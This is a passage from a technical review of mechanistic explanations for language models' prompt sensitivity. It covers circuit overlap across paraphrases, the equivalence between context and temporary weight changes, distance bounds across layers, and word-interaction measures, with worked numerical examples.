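The circuit failed on templates with an added adverb, and activations from the sentences without a distracting noun had only a weak effect in the other templates. Yao and colleagues also chose some neurons by hand and say that their circuit isn't the complete mechanism. A second head carries some of the same information. But the results show that one small circuit can do most of the computation across several sentence structures.

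This seems to contradict the near-zero overlap in GPT-2 small, but the two studies used different sentences. In the relative-clause and prepositional sentences that Yao and colleagues used, the subject comes well before the verb, so the model always has to carry forward whether the subject is singular or plural. The GPT-2 study also included many prompts in which the noun that determines the verb's form came last.

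Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, report that circuits for different prompts in GPT-2 small share a core of connections. The model's task was to name the recipient, for example Amy when Amy and Laura get a snack and Laura gives it away. They compared seven circuits, each limited to 500 connections: one for a single prompt, five for related prompts, and one averaged over 1,000 prompts. All seven shared 66 connections, whereas seven random circuits of that size would almost never share even one. The average overlap between circuits was about 0.3.

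The related prompts that Wu and Barez call paraphrases are other items from the same dataset with different names, places or objects, so they differ more in content than in phrasing. It is also unclear whether the 66 connections could do the task alone.

Wu and Barez's experiment on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, used real paraphrases. GPT-4o reworded each question nine times, and they found a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from each of the ten wordings, including the original. They then measured how well each circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on the original wording. The best circuit with 5,000 connections, 1.3% of the total, recovered about 60% of that behaviour on average. Circuits found only from the original wording needed about 200,000 connections to do as well.

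A paraphrase can yield a better circuit for the original prompt, which would be strange if the two wordings relied on entirely different connections. Wu and Barez think the scores from a single prompt are too noisy to pick out exactly the right connections, so a paraphrase offers another chance to find them. Part of the benefit comes from having ten attempts, since random changes to the scores sometimes also produced small, faithful circuits, but paraphrases worked better.

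### What the overlap figures measure

Overlap depends heavily on what researchers count. Imagine that one wording uses five heads, A to E, with these connections between them:

A→C, B→D, C→E, D→E

A second wording adds a sixth head, F, and uses these:

A→D, B→C, C→E, D→F

The two circuits share five of six heads, an overlap of 0.83, but only one of seven connections, C→E, an overlap of 0.14. If C sends E a different signal under each wording, the overlap is zero by Franco and colleagues' measure.

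Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a similar gap when they compared circuits for different examples of one task in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. When they counted whole attention heads and MLP layers, a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit also appeared in the circuits of at least half of the examples. The median fell to 3.9% when they counted single MLP neurons.

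High overlap between whole components isn't strong evidence for a shared task mechanism either. In the same models, circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, and removing another task's circuit hurt accuracy on a task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. A core shared by several wordings could therefore consist of parts that the model uses for almost any text. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare that core with the one shared by unrelated prompts.

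Low overlap is just as ambiguous. Li and Subramani used two discovery methods on the same task and found an overlap of only 0.23 between the resulting circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) shows that one task can have several small, faithful circuits with little shared structure. Its method searches for new circuits while penalising overlap with those it has already found. If many circuits explain a task equally well, a slight change in the scores could make the search return a different one even though the model works in the same way.

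A better test is to take a circuit from one version of a task and try it on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this for 136 pairs of versions across four tasks and three models. The versions differed in sentence structure, complexity or subject matter. For example, one might use active sentences and the other passive, or one might mention two people and the other three. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other version. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did.

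Overlap barely predicted these outcomes. Its median was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did. When only one circuit transferred, the two versions may still use the same method, with one needing an extra step.

A circuit that works on several templates might still contain several mechanisms if it was found using all of those templates. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using a mix of sums and questions about which object was in which box. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes, but it combined parts of two separate circuits. When the researchers found a circuit for each task alone, it failed on the other task. This objection doesn't apply to Yao and colleagues' circuit, which they built from one template before testing it on others.

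The main studies differ in so many respects that their figures can't be compared directly:

| Study | Models | Task | What changed in the prompt | Unit counted | Result | Only correct answers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-2 small (124M), Pythia-160M | Agreement and two others | Mostly sentence structure | Connections | Near-zero overlap between two template groups for agreement in GPT-2 small | No |
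| Franco and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M | Naming the recipient | Name order, surrounding words | Connections with their signals | Clusters by name order or by wording, depending on the model | Yes |
| Davidson and colleagues | Llama 3B and 8B | About 50 short tasks | Instructions or examples | Heads | 4 to 7 of 20 heads shared | Yes |
| Rai and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Four tasks | Structure, complexity, subject matter | Connections | Median overlap 0.45 to 0.55 | No |
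| Wu and Barez | GPT-2 small | Naming the recipient | Names, places, objects | Connections | Average overlap about 0.3 | No |
| Yao and colleagues | Pythia-1b | Agreement | Sentence structure | Neurons and one head | 67% to 89% of the effect in each template | No |

Few of these comparisons involve what most people would call a paraphrase. Where researchers have checked one, the circuits can overlap heavily. In one case, in a model that grades other models' output, the overlap reached 74.9% of connections.

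### From different circuits to different answers

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what researchers counted and how far they changed the prompt. A model can use many of the same heads under two wordings but connect them somewhat differently and send different signals through them. A new sentence structure can also require an extra step, but none of these differences requires a separate algorithm for each wording.

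The remaining disagreement is about how much the wording-specific parts matter. In Pythia-160M, Franco and colleagues found that surface wording alone was enough to separate the circuits. In the larger Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues found one main route that worked across several sentence structures. Differences in model size, task or method might explain the different results. Franco and colleagues gave equal weight to every connection they traced, so two circuits can look very different because of many minor differences. Yao and colleagues concentrated on one strong route and could have overlooked alternatives.

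There is also little evidence that switching circuits changes a model's answer. Franco and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the different circuits they found all led to the right answer. The other studies didn't compare successful and failed wordings of the same question. Pythia-1b switched circuits during training without losing much accuracy. It learned agreement early with two heads in layer 15, and later relied mainly on the head in layer 13.

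Switching circuits could still cause errors if one of the circuits is faulty. Rai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which language models made mistakes with closing parentheses when faulty mechanisms outweighed sound ones. A rewording might change that balance. If it did so by changing where heads attend, the selection account would explain the change of circuit, and the two views would not be alternatives.

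## The view that context acts as a temporary change to the next layer's weights

The accounts so far treat a model's weights as fixed and explain the effect of wording by the information that attention heads deliver. In July 2025 a team at Google Research proved that, for an attention layer followed by an MLP layer, running the pair with a context gives exactly the same output as running it without the context but with a particular change to the MLP's first weight matrix. The model behaves as if the prompt had temporarily changed the MLP's weights, so two wordings of the same request could act as slightly different weight changes.

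The team's main interest was in-context learning, which happens without any lasting change to a model's weights. A temporary change looks like a natural explanation.

### The theorem and its derivation

Let x be the current token, the one whose successor the model has to predict, and let C be the context, meaning the text before it. The formula uses four more symbols:

- a is the output of the attention layer at x when the model runs without the context.
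- a_C is the output at the same position with the context.
- W is the first weight matrix of the MLP. (It is the earlier W_in transposed, because the vectors here are columns and W multiplies them from the left.)
- ΔW is the change to W.

In the simplest block, the attention output affects the result only through the product W a_C. A changed matrix therefore gives the same result without the context if

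(W + ΔW) a = W a_C

Subtracting W a from both sides leaves ΔW a = W (a_C − a). One solution is

ΔW = W (a_C − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. To check it, multiply both sides by a. The product aᵀa equals ‖a‖², so the two cancel and W (a_C − a) remains. The only condition is that a isn't zero.

This matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one, and its product with any vector is a multiple of the column W (a_C − a). Other matrices also satisfy the equation. The paper uses this one because it has the smallest sum of squared entries. It also doesn't change the MLP's response to any vector perpendicular to a.

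The formula also works for part of a context. If a prompt contains an instruction and a question, ΔW represents the instruction alone when a is the attention output with the question but without the instruction.

### Two wordings in numbers

Let W be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors as they are. Suppose the attention output is (1, 0) without the context and (1, 1) with it. Then a_C − a is (0, 1), ‖a‖² is 1, and

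ΔW = [[0, 0], [1, 0]]

with each inner bracket a row of the matrix. The changed matrix W + ΔW is [[1, 0], [1, 1]]. Applied to (1, 0), it gives (1, 1), exactly as if the context were there.

Now suppose a paraphrase of the context leads to an attention output of (1, 0.5). The weight change becomes [[0, 0], [0.5, 0]], and the changed matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.5). If a later unit computes

ReLU(z₂ − 0.75)

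where z₂ is the second number in the result, it outputs 0.25 for the first wording and 0 for the second. The paraphrase has switched the unit off.

This application to wording follows from the formula, but the Google team didn't test it, and their experiments contain no paraphrases. One can also reach the same conclusion without mentioning weights: attention delivered 0.5 where it had delivered 1, and 0.5 is below the threshold. In general, if two wordings end in the same current token and produce attention outputs a₁ and a₂, their weight changes differ by

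ΔW₁ − ΔW₂ = W (a₁ − a₂) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

So the weight changes differ only when attention has delivered something different.

The size of a weight change can be a misleading measure of the context's effect. If the attention output were (0.1, 0) without the context and (0.1, 1) with it, the context would again add (0, 1), but the nonzero entry of ΔW would be 10 instead of 1. The entry would be larger only because of the attention output in the run without the context, and that run never takes place when someone uses the model.

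### From one block to a whole model

In a real transformer, the residual stream also carries the attention output past the MLP. Changing W corrects what the MLP computes but not this copy, so the theorem also requires adding a_C − a to the constant vector, or bias, at the end of the MLP.

The original result covered only the last position and the first block. In December 2025 Innocenti and Achour, in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended it to every position and every block, and to blocks that normalise their inputs. They also corrected the treatment of residual connections, which had left the current token's own vector out of the MLP's input. Their general formula is

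ΔW = W (g − f) fᵀ / ‖f‖²

where g and f are the full input to the MLP with and without the context. Written like this, the weight change is plainly a restatement of the change in the MLP's input.

The Google team later proved a version for stacks of blocks and checked it on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear functions. Each prompt listed inputs to an unknown function with their values, and the model had to give the value for a new input. Over 100 test tasks, the blocks' outputs with the context agreed to about one millionth with their outputs when the context was removed and the weights were changed instead. Innocenti and Achour found a similar match in a five-layer model on the same kind of task.

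Many current language models have no biases, so the second change has to be made elsewhere. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) make it to a vector that rescales the MLP's output in Google's Gemma models, and to the MLP's last weight matrix in Llama models. They first run the model with the full prompt and record every block's output. They then go through the layers again without the prompt and compute, for each one, the change that reproduces the recorded output.

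Goldwaser and colleagues asked Gemma 3 1B for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot, and recomputed the weights for every token. With 32-bit numbers, the model with changed weights and no prompt chose the same token as the original at every step. With less precise 16-bit numbers, it chose the same token 87.5% of the time, and every time after they switched to a numerically more stable formula. Falcon-7B matched at both precisions.

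These checks confirm that the algebra holds in working language models. They couldn't have been evidence against the view that context acts as a weight change, though, because a mismatch would only have meant a rounding or programming error.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

The idea that reading examples resembles training on them is a few years older than the theorem. Models learn their weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. Suppose a prompt contains N examples, each an input xᵢ with its value yᵢ, and someone fits a linear model y = Vx to them. Starting from V = 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, gives

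V = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀ

The prediction for a new input x is then

Vx = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

This has the form of an attention head without softmax. The product xᵢ · x is the attention score, and yᵢ is the value the head copies. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and a step size of 0.4, V is 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, and the prediction for 3 is 6. The head gets the same answer by weighting the values 2 and 4 by the scores 3 and 6 and multiplying the sum, 30, by 0.2. A single attention layer with suitable weights can therefore do one step of gradient descent on a small linear model as it processes the prompt.

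It is unclear whether language models do this. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, pointed out that the supporting work either set the weights by hand or trained models on the same narrow family of tasks used to test them. At the size of LLaMA-7B, one of the hand-built designs would need query and key matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. Reordering the examples in a prompt can also change a language model's answer, whereas a gradient step that averages over all the examples gives the same result in any order. Shen and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B with eight examples in ten different orders and confirmed that reading examples and training on them differ in how much order matters.

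Damai Dai and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2023, about full-sized language models. They reported that examples in a prompt change a model's attention outputs in a similar direction to fine-tuning the model on those examples. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023), Deutch, Magar and colleagues repeated the comparison with a missing control, an untrained transformer. An untrained model can't learn from examples in its prompt, so any similarity it shows must have another source.

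On the measure of attention outputs, where 1 means the same direction, the untrained model scored at least as high as the trained one on four of five datasets, and neither scored above 0.18. On a second measure, based on attention scores, the trained model scored higher on three of the five. Deutch and colleagues also showed that the original way of normalising the outputs could give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25. Fine-tuning adjusts each layer using information from the layers above it, which isn't available when a model processes a prompt from the bottom layer up.

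The Google theorem avoids the objection about order, because a reordered prompt gives a different a_C and so a different ΔW. It has its own link to gradient descent. As the context grows by one token at a time, ΔW changes, and the team writes each change as a gradient step. The loss for each step, the quantity that the step is meant to reduce, is

L(W) = trace(Dᵀ W)

where D is a matrix proportional to the change itself, with the opposite sign. The gradient of this loss is always D, so the step comes out right by construction. One can describe any sequence of weights in this way. If a single weight goes from 1 to 1.4 and then to 1.1, it follows gradient descent with a step size of 1 on the losses −0.4W and then 0.3W. Nothing in these losses measures whether the model's predictions are correct.

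Goldwaser and colleagues derive the same form for modern models. They write that the weight changes are "not merely algebraic rearrangements" because of this connection. But the connection is also algebra, so it can't show that the model is learning.

The Google team found better evidence by comparing the implicit weight changes with real training. They gave a one-layer transformer a growing list of examples of a linear function and computed ΔW after each one. Separately, they fine-tuned the same matrix on the same examples, one at a time. The error on new inputs fell in a similar way in both cases, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in closely matching directions. The theorem doesn't guarantee this similarity, so it is a finding about the trained model. But the model had only one layer and had learned only this task, and the team didn't run the untrained control that had seriously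 undermined the earlier claim.

They also replaced the attention layer with a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. An exact ΔW still exists, because the proof doesn't depend on how a_C is computed. With attention, ΔW changed less with each further example, but with the recurrent network the changes never settled down. So whatever makes transformers better at learning from a prompt must lie in how attention computes its output, which the theorem doesn't cover.

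### Compressing a prompt into one fixed change

Each ΔW is exact for only one token. Suppose that at another token the attention output is (0, 1) without the context, and the context adds (0.5, 0). The weight change is then [[0, 0.5], [0, 0]]. The earlier change, [[0, 0], [1, 0]], turns (0, 1) into (0, 0), so it would add nothing at this token. Generating a sentence with weight changes in place of the context would still require running the model with the context at every token to compute them.

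The Google team therefore looked for a single change, which they call a thought patch, that comes as close as possible to the right one at many tokens. They find it by least squares, minimising

Σₖ ‖Δ aₖ − W (a_C,ₖ − aₖ)‖²

over a sample of tokens k. For the two tokens above, the patch is [[0, 0.5], [1, 0]], which is exact for both. A third token with an attention output of (1, 1) would then receive (0.5, 1), whether or not the context would really have added that. In a one-layer model of linear functions, patches fitted to more tokens (up to 100) came closer to the full model on new ones.

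Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), the same team with one new member, tested the method on Gemma 3 1B in *Transmuting prompts into weights*. Ten examples were enough to compress "Sum the numbers:" or "Multiply the numbers:" into a weight patch that reached 100% accuracy on new triples of single digits with no instruction in the prompt. When the task was to make toxic sentences polite, 6.2% of outputs were toxic with the patch and 6.7% with the instruction. The patch did much worse than the instruction at naming capitals, with 47.6% correct against 79.0%.

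Exact weight changes exist for any prompt, but a fixed patch can fail. When a fixed patch works on new inputs, the instruction must have a fairly uniform effect across them. This fits the idea of a shared task signal, and part of the patch is an average of differences in attention output, built much like a function vector.

This work comes closest to testing wording in an experiment with invented dictionaries. Mazzawi and colleagues compressed a list of keys and values into a patch, using questions phrased in three ways, such as "the value of [entry] is" for the model to complete. They then tested the patch on those phrasings and three new ones, such as asking what the dictionary stores under a given key.

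| Entries in the dictionary | Accuracy, same phrasings | Accuracy, new phrasings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

A new phrasing gives the MLP input vectors that the patch was not fitted to, so its effect on them is almost unconstrained. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to particular prompt structures. With the dictionary in the prompt, the unpatched model answered every question in the original phrasings correctly, but they don't report its accuracy on the new ones. Some of the loss could therefore be ordinary prompt sensitivity. The patch probably causes most of it, and a patch that overfits is weak evidence about how the model processes a real prompt.

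### What the weight description adds

A transformer computes a_C and multiplies it by the unchanged W, without ever computing ΔW. To calculate ΔW, a researcher must first run the model with the context to get a_C, so the formula can't explain why attention produced that output or why a paraphrase produced a different one. The formula also holds for any weights, including random ones, and for any context, including a useless one, so if a model answers one wording correctly and another wrongly, there is an exact weight change for each.

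The theorem doesn't establish where the context has its effect either. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many weight changes reproduce the same output, and that the whole effect of a prompt could in principle be put into the last layer, though this causes numerical problems in practice. The point is even clearer in models such as GPT-J, where the attention and MLP layers work side by side, so the MLP doesn't read the attention output of its own block. An exact change to the MLP's weights still exists, because one can always alter the MLP's output to make up for the missing attention output. Goldwaser and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't show that a transformer "explicitly executes this exact learning algorithm".

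The weight description of prompt sensitivity is compatible with the selection account. If a paraphrase makes an attention head attend to different tokens, a_C changes, and ΔW expresses that change as a change in weights. The weight description has some practical use, since it lets us compare prompts with direct edits to a model's weights, and it explains why simple recipes for such edits often work.

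A researcher could also use the fixed patch to compare two wordings of an instruction, one of which often fails, by compressing each into its own patch. If the patch from the worse wording failed on the same questions as the wording itself, the wording would have a fairly constant effect across questions. If both patches worked equally well, the trouble would more likely lie in how the wording interacts with particular questions, which is where Sadrieh found most of the variation. Mazzawi and colleagues compressed only one wording of each instruction.

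## The view that small differences in wording grow from layer to layer

A paraphrase changes some of the vectors that enter the first layer, and every later layer builds on them. If each layer enlarged the difference a little, two prompts with similar vectors at the start could have very different ones by the last layer. Prompt sensitivity would then be a general property of deep networks and wouldn't require any particular head or task signal to fail.

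Liu and Chu (2026) make the most direct case for this view in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. They argue that a language model pushes apart prompts that have the same meaning as it processes them, whereas an image classifier pulls pictures of the same class together.

### A bound on the change in probability

Let h₀ and h₁ be the vectors that two wordings produce at some layer, and let log π(y | h) be the log-probability that the rest of the network gives to the next token y when it continues from h. For a small step away from h₀, the log-probability changes by roughly the gradient times the step:

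log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the gradient at h₀, a vector that records how strongly each coordinate affects the log-probability. The terms left out shrink with the square of the distance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so to first order

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

Suppose g is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. A step of (3, 4) has length 5 and changes the log-probability by 2.5, which equals the bound. A step of (4, −3) has the same length and the same bound, but it changes the log-probability by 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. The bound describes the worst case, in which the change of wording points in the direction that affects the output most. Llama-3.2-3B's vectors have 3,072 dimensions, so a random step would typically produce about 2% of the change that the bound allows. Differences in wording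 aren't random steps, but we can't tell from the bound how closely they align with the gradient.

### Distances in eleven models

Liu and Chu combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets, and added 500 open-ended instructions. They tested 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. For the multiple-choice questions, y was the letter of the correct option.

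On the ARC Challenge science questions, the distance between two wordings in Llama-3.2-3B rose from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but not enough to compensate, so the bound rose, as it did in the other ten models. Liu and Chu conclude that these models have no internal clustering that would force two wordings toward the same log-probability.

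They also compared kinds of rewording by the distance each produced, since a larger distance raises the bound:

- Moving the answer instruction from the end of the prompt to the start produced a larger distance than adding a word near the end, in every model.
- Typing errors usually produced the largest distance among small edits, followed by changes to spacing, case and punctuation, and then by paraphrases of one to three words. Liu and Chu suggest that typing errors do most to break up the usual tokens.
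- A synonym in the second half of the template mattered more than one in the first half in the smaller Qwen1.5 models, and less in the 4-billion-parameter one. The older GPT-2 and Pythia models showed no such switch with size.

The main text and the appendix contradict each other on whether replacing words matters more than moving them. All of these comparisons rank rewordings by distance, which may not match how much they change the model's answers.

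Liu and Chu compared the bound with an existing measure of behaviour, PromptSensiScore. For each question, this is the share of template pairs in which the model is right under one template and wrong under the other. Twelve templates make 66 pairs, so a model that is right under 11 templates and wrong under one scores 11/66, or 0.17. Within each model family, a higher average bound went with a higher score. However, the text gives no correlation coefficient, and each family has only two or three models, which also differ in depth and width.

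### Problems with the bound

For a given pair of prompts and a given token, the actual change in log-probability is a single number, while the bound differs at every layer. If the inequality held at every layer, only the lowest bound would matter, even if the bound rose in later layers.

The bound can't be relied on at every layer, for two reasons. First, the linear approximation holds only for small distances, and 70 may not be small. Second, the formula compares only one vector per prompt, apparently the one at the last position, so it leaves out information that attention heads have yet to copy from other positions. For example, "Paris is in" and "Paris lies in" end in the same token, so the distance and the bound are zero at the bottom of the network, but the outputs can still differ.

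Liu and Chu's appendix contains evidence that the bound poorly predicts how much the log-probability changes. When they took y to be a random digit instead of an option letter, the bound was higher, but the actual change was much smaller.

Their causal test has a different weakness. They ran the model on one wording and replaced its vector at one layer with the vector from the other wording. In Qwen1.5-4B on ARC, the two wordings differed by an average of 2.49 in log-probability before the replacement, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the vector a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the difference to 1.66. Replacing it halfway through reduced the difference to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through, to 0.73. The other models and datasets showed the same pattern.

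Liu and Chu take this as confirmation that distance causes sensitivity, but the test is built in a way that removes the difference in output whatever its cause. After the last layer, the output depends only on the vector at the last position, so overwriting that vector there would make the outputs of any two prompts identical. The overwrite also changes both the vector's direction and its distance from the other vector. A more specific test would change the length of the gap between the vectors but not its direction, and compare the result with a random gap of the same length.

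If Liu and Chu had overwritten the vectors at every position in their test, no difference could have remained, so they presumably replaced only the vector at the last position. The remaining 0.73 would then have come through attention heads in the top quarter of the network, which still took input from the rest of the original prompt. Those heads would have been adding new differences late in the network, which is hard to describe as the growth of an early difference.

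### Distance and vector length

Two vectors can move apart simply because both get longer. If they have the same length r and a cosine similarity of c, the distance between them is

r · √(2 − 2c)

If two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the distance between them is about 4.5 when both have length 10 and about 45 when both have length 100, although the angle between them is the same.

Vectors in the residual stream get longer from layer to layer. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that adding each layer's output to a running total tends to lengthen it unless the additions systematically point against it. The extra length has little effect on the next layer because, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out, most transformers normalise a vector before each layer processes it. The layer therefore responds to the vector's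 direction far more than to its size.

Liu and Chu normalised the vectors in their image classifier, so the distance between two of them can never exceed 2. They didn't normalise the vectors in the language models, since a distance of 70 would then be impossible. This undermines the contrast between the classifier and the language models. Even the classifier pulled images of the same class together only in its first three stages, and pushed them apart again in the fourth and last.

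The same growth appears between prompts that have nothing in common. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) compared the last-position vectors of 10,000 Wikipedia excerpts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and found that distances between excerpts grew with depth. Average cosine similarity stayed around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia, while the vectors' length grew in much the same pattern as the distances. One would therefore expect the distance between almost any two texts to grow with depth, whether or not they mean the same thing.

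Vector length affects the bound less than it affects the distance. At the last layer, doubling the length of both vectors doubles the distance but halves the gradient, because the model normalises the vector before using it to compute the output. Greater length alone therefore probably doesn't explain the rise in the bound.

Relative distances can grow too. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same texts or images under two different instructions. The distance between the resulting vectors grew from 1–10% of their length in early layers to 32–100% at the top (they reported the squared ratio, which rose from 0.0001–0.01 to 0.1–1). But these prompts ask for different things, so a competent model has to separate them. The language-model prompts also end in the same tokens, so their vectors at the last token start out identical and can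 only move apart.

For paraphrases, one measure that ignores length gives nearly the opposite result. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) paired sentences such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care", then checked whether nearest neighbours among the originals were also close among the paraphrases. In DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), this similarity was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it clearly fell only at the last layer. Two smaller models behaved similarly.

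The central layers thus seem to make the representations of sentences with the same meaning more similar. However, the measure wouldn't detect a shift that moved all the paraphrases by the same amount, and Acevedo and colleagues didn't test whether the model's answers agreed.

### Whether layers amplify small changes

Dynamical systems theory has a precise version of the growth claim. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a factor per layer that is below 1 if two nearby inputs converge and above 1 if they separate. If every layer multiplied the distance between them by 1.1, a difference would grow 14-fold over 28 layers. With a factor of 0.95, it would shrink to about a quarter.

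Experiments that alter a model's vectors mostly find resistance to small changes. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that turning vectors slightly at an early layer, without changing their length, had little effect near the top of the model. Earlier work that it cites found that this resistance was stronger when more layers lay between the change and the measurement, which is the opposite of steady growth. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that the layers funnel vectors toward regions that produce coherent text.

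*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) helps explain how a model can resist most small changes and still be sensitive to some. Its experiments gradually changed the vector after the first layer from one prompt's to another's. The output barely changed within each stable region but changed sharply at the boundary. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and model size. Two paraphrases would therefore get nearly the same output if they fell in the same region, but could get different answers if a boundary separated them. How much a wording difference grows would then depend on the question, as it must to fit Sadrieh's results, but the experiments didn't measure how often paraphrases cross a boundary.

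*Chaos in reason* (2026) provides some evidence for more general growth, reporting signs of deterministic chaos in models that reason step by step. Part of that evidence concerns generated text, where each token becomes input for the next. A small difference can easily grow over hundreds of tokens even if it doesn't grow over the layers that produce a single token.

### Maps from one instruction to another

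Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested whether a single rule could predict how a change of prompt moves a model's vectors. No such rule would exist if the change simply scattered them. They gave a model a set of short stories, first with the question "What topic is this text about?" and then with "What emotion does this text express?" They recorded the vector at the last position each time, fitted one map from the first set of vectors to the second, and tested it on stories left out of the fit. They used six datasets, three language models and three models that also take images as input.

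They compared five classes of map, each of which includes the one before:

| Map | Formula | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift | x + b | Move every vector by the same amount |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | Also turn or reflect the whole set and change its size |
| Rotation with separate scaling | b + (x − a)QD | Also stretch each axis by a different factor |
| Affine | b + (x − a)M | Also mix dimensions in any linear way |
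| Nonlinear | b + f(x − a) | Bend the set, using a small neural network f |

In the formulas, a and b are vectors, c is a number, Q is a rotation or reflection, D stretches the axes and M is any matrix.

Shifts explained the largest share of the change, especially in early layers. This fits with the success of function vectors, which are also shifts. Affine mixing added the next largest share on average, followed by rotation, while separate scaling and nonlinear bending added little.

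A map can explain most of the change without recovering the task structure. Under the question about emotion, stories with the same emotion move closer together. A shift can't produce this because it leaves the distances between stories unchanged, and a rotation with uniform scaling can't because it changes all the distances by the same factor. So neither class can improve the scores that Cheng and Kriegeskorte use for task structure. Separate scaling improved the scores somewhat, and affine maps were the first to nearly match the structure under the second question. Nonlinear maps did slightly better.

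To test the effect on answers, the researchers replaced the last-position vector at one layer with its mapped version and let the model continue. In one example, an image model received photographs with the question "What is the capital of France?" and answered "Paris". A shift fitted to the question "How many people are in this image?" made it answer "two" in the printed examples, whatever the photograph showed. Affine maps produced different counts for different photographs. In five of seven cases, the count matched the model's answer when the researchers inserted the actual vector from the counting prompt. Rotation with uniform scaling also matched in five of seven cases, even though it can't improve the structure scores, so those scores predict behaviour poorly in this example.

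These experiments mostly change the instruction, but one check changes only the wording. Cheng and Kriegeskorte wrote three paraphrases of the second question, fitted maps to the vectors each paraphrase produced, and tested those maps against the vectors from the original wording. In all but the earliest layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the maps did almost as well as maps fitted to the original wording. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, they came close only in the deeper layers. In both models, then, the effect of wording shrank relative to the effect of the instruction as depth increased.

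This is evidence against runaway growth, but it doesn't show that the remaining differences are harmless. Suppose the squared distance between the topic and emotion vectors is 100 and the squared distance between two wordings of the emotion question is 3. A map that reproduced the wrong wording perfectly would still explain 97% of the change. If the last 3% pointed along the gradient in Liu and Chu's bound, it could change a close answer. Like the rank-one weight change, such a map describes a difference between two runs without explaining how attention produced it.

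### Interactions between input words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look for instability in how a model combines the words of a question. They hide some of the words behind a mask token and record v, the log-odds of the right answer. The interaction effect of a set of words S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) · v(S′)

where the sum runs over every subset S′ of S, v(S′) is the score with only those words visible, and |S| is the number of words in S.

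For example, "green hand" is an idiom for a beginner. Suppose the score for that meaning is 0 with both words hidden, 0.1 with only "green" visible, 0.3 with only "hand" visible, and 2.0 with both visible. The interaction between them is 2.0 − 0.1 − 0.3 + 0 = 1.6, the part of the score that neither word produces alone. The effects always add up to the full score because of how they are defined, so this isn't evidence that the model computes this way. Qin and colleagues also include a second kind of interaction, which any single word in the set can trigger.

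They keep the question and its options fixed and change only the template. In one case, the model had to choose which of four animals does not lay eggs. It correctly chose dogs, but changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template made it choose a wrong answer. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. The template change had altered how the model combined words in the question. Sadrieh's figures suggest that this kind of dependence is common.

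When two templates produced different answers, about half of the larger interactions changed sign, and only 3% to 7% kept both their sign and roughly their size. But most of the larger interactions were also unstable when the answer stayed the same, so an unstable interaction is weak evidence that an answer will change. The same is true of the changes in attention that Franco and colleagues traced.

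To compare models, Qin and colleagues average the relative change over all interactions that are large under at least one template:

|I − I′| / ((|I| + |I′|) / 2)

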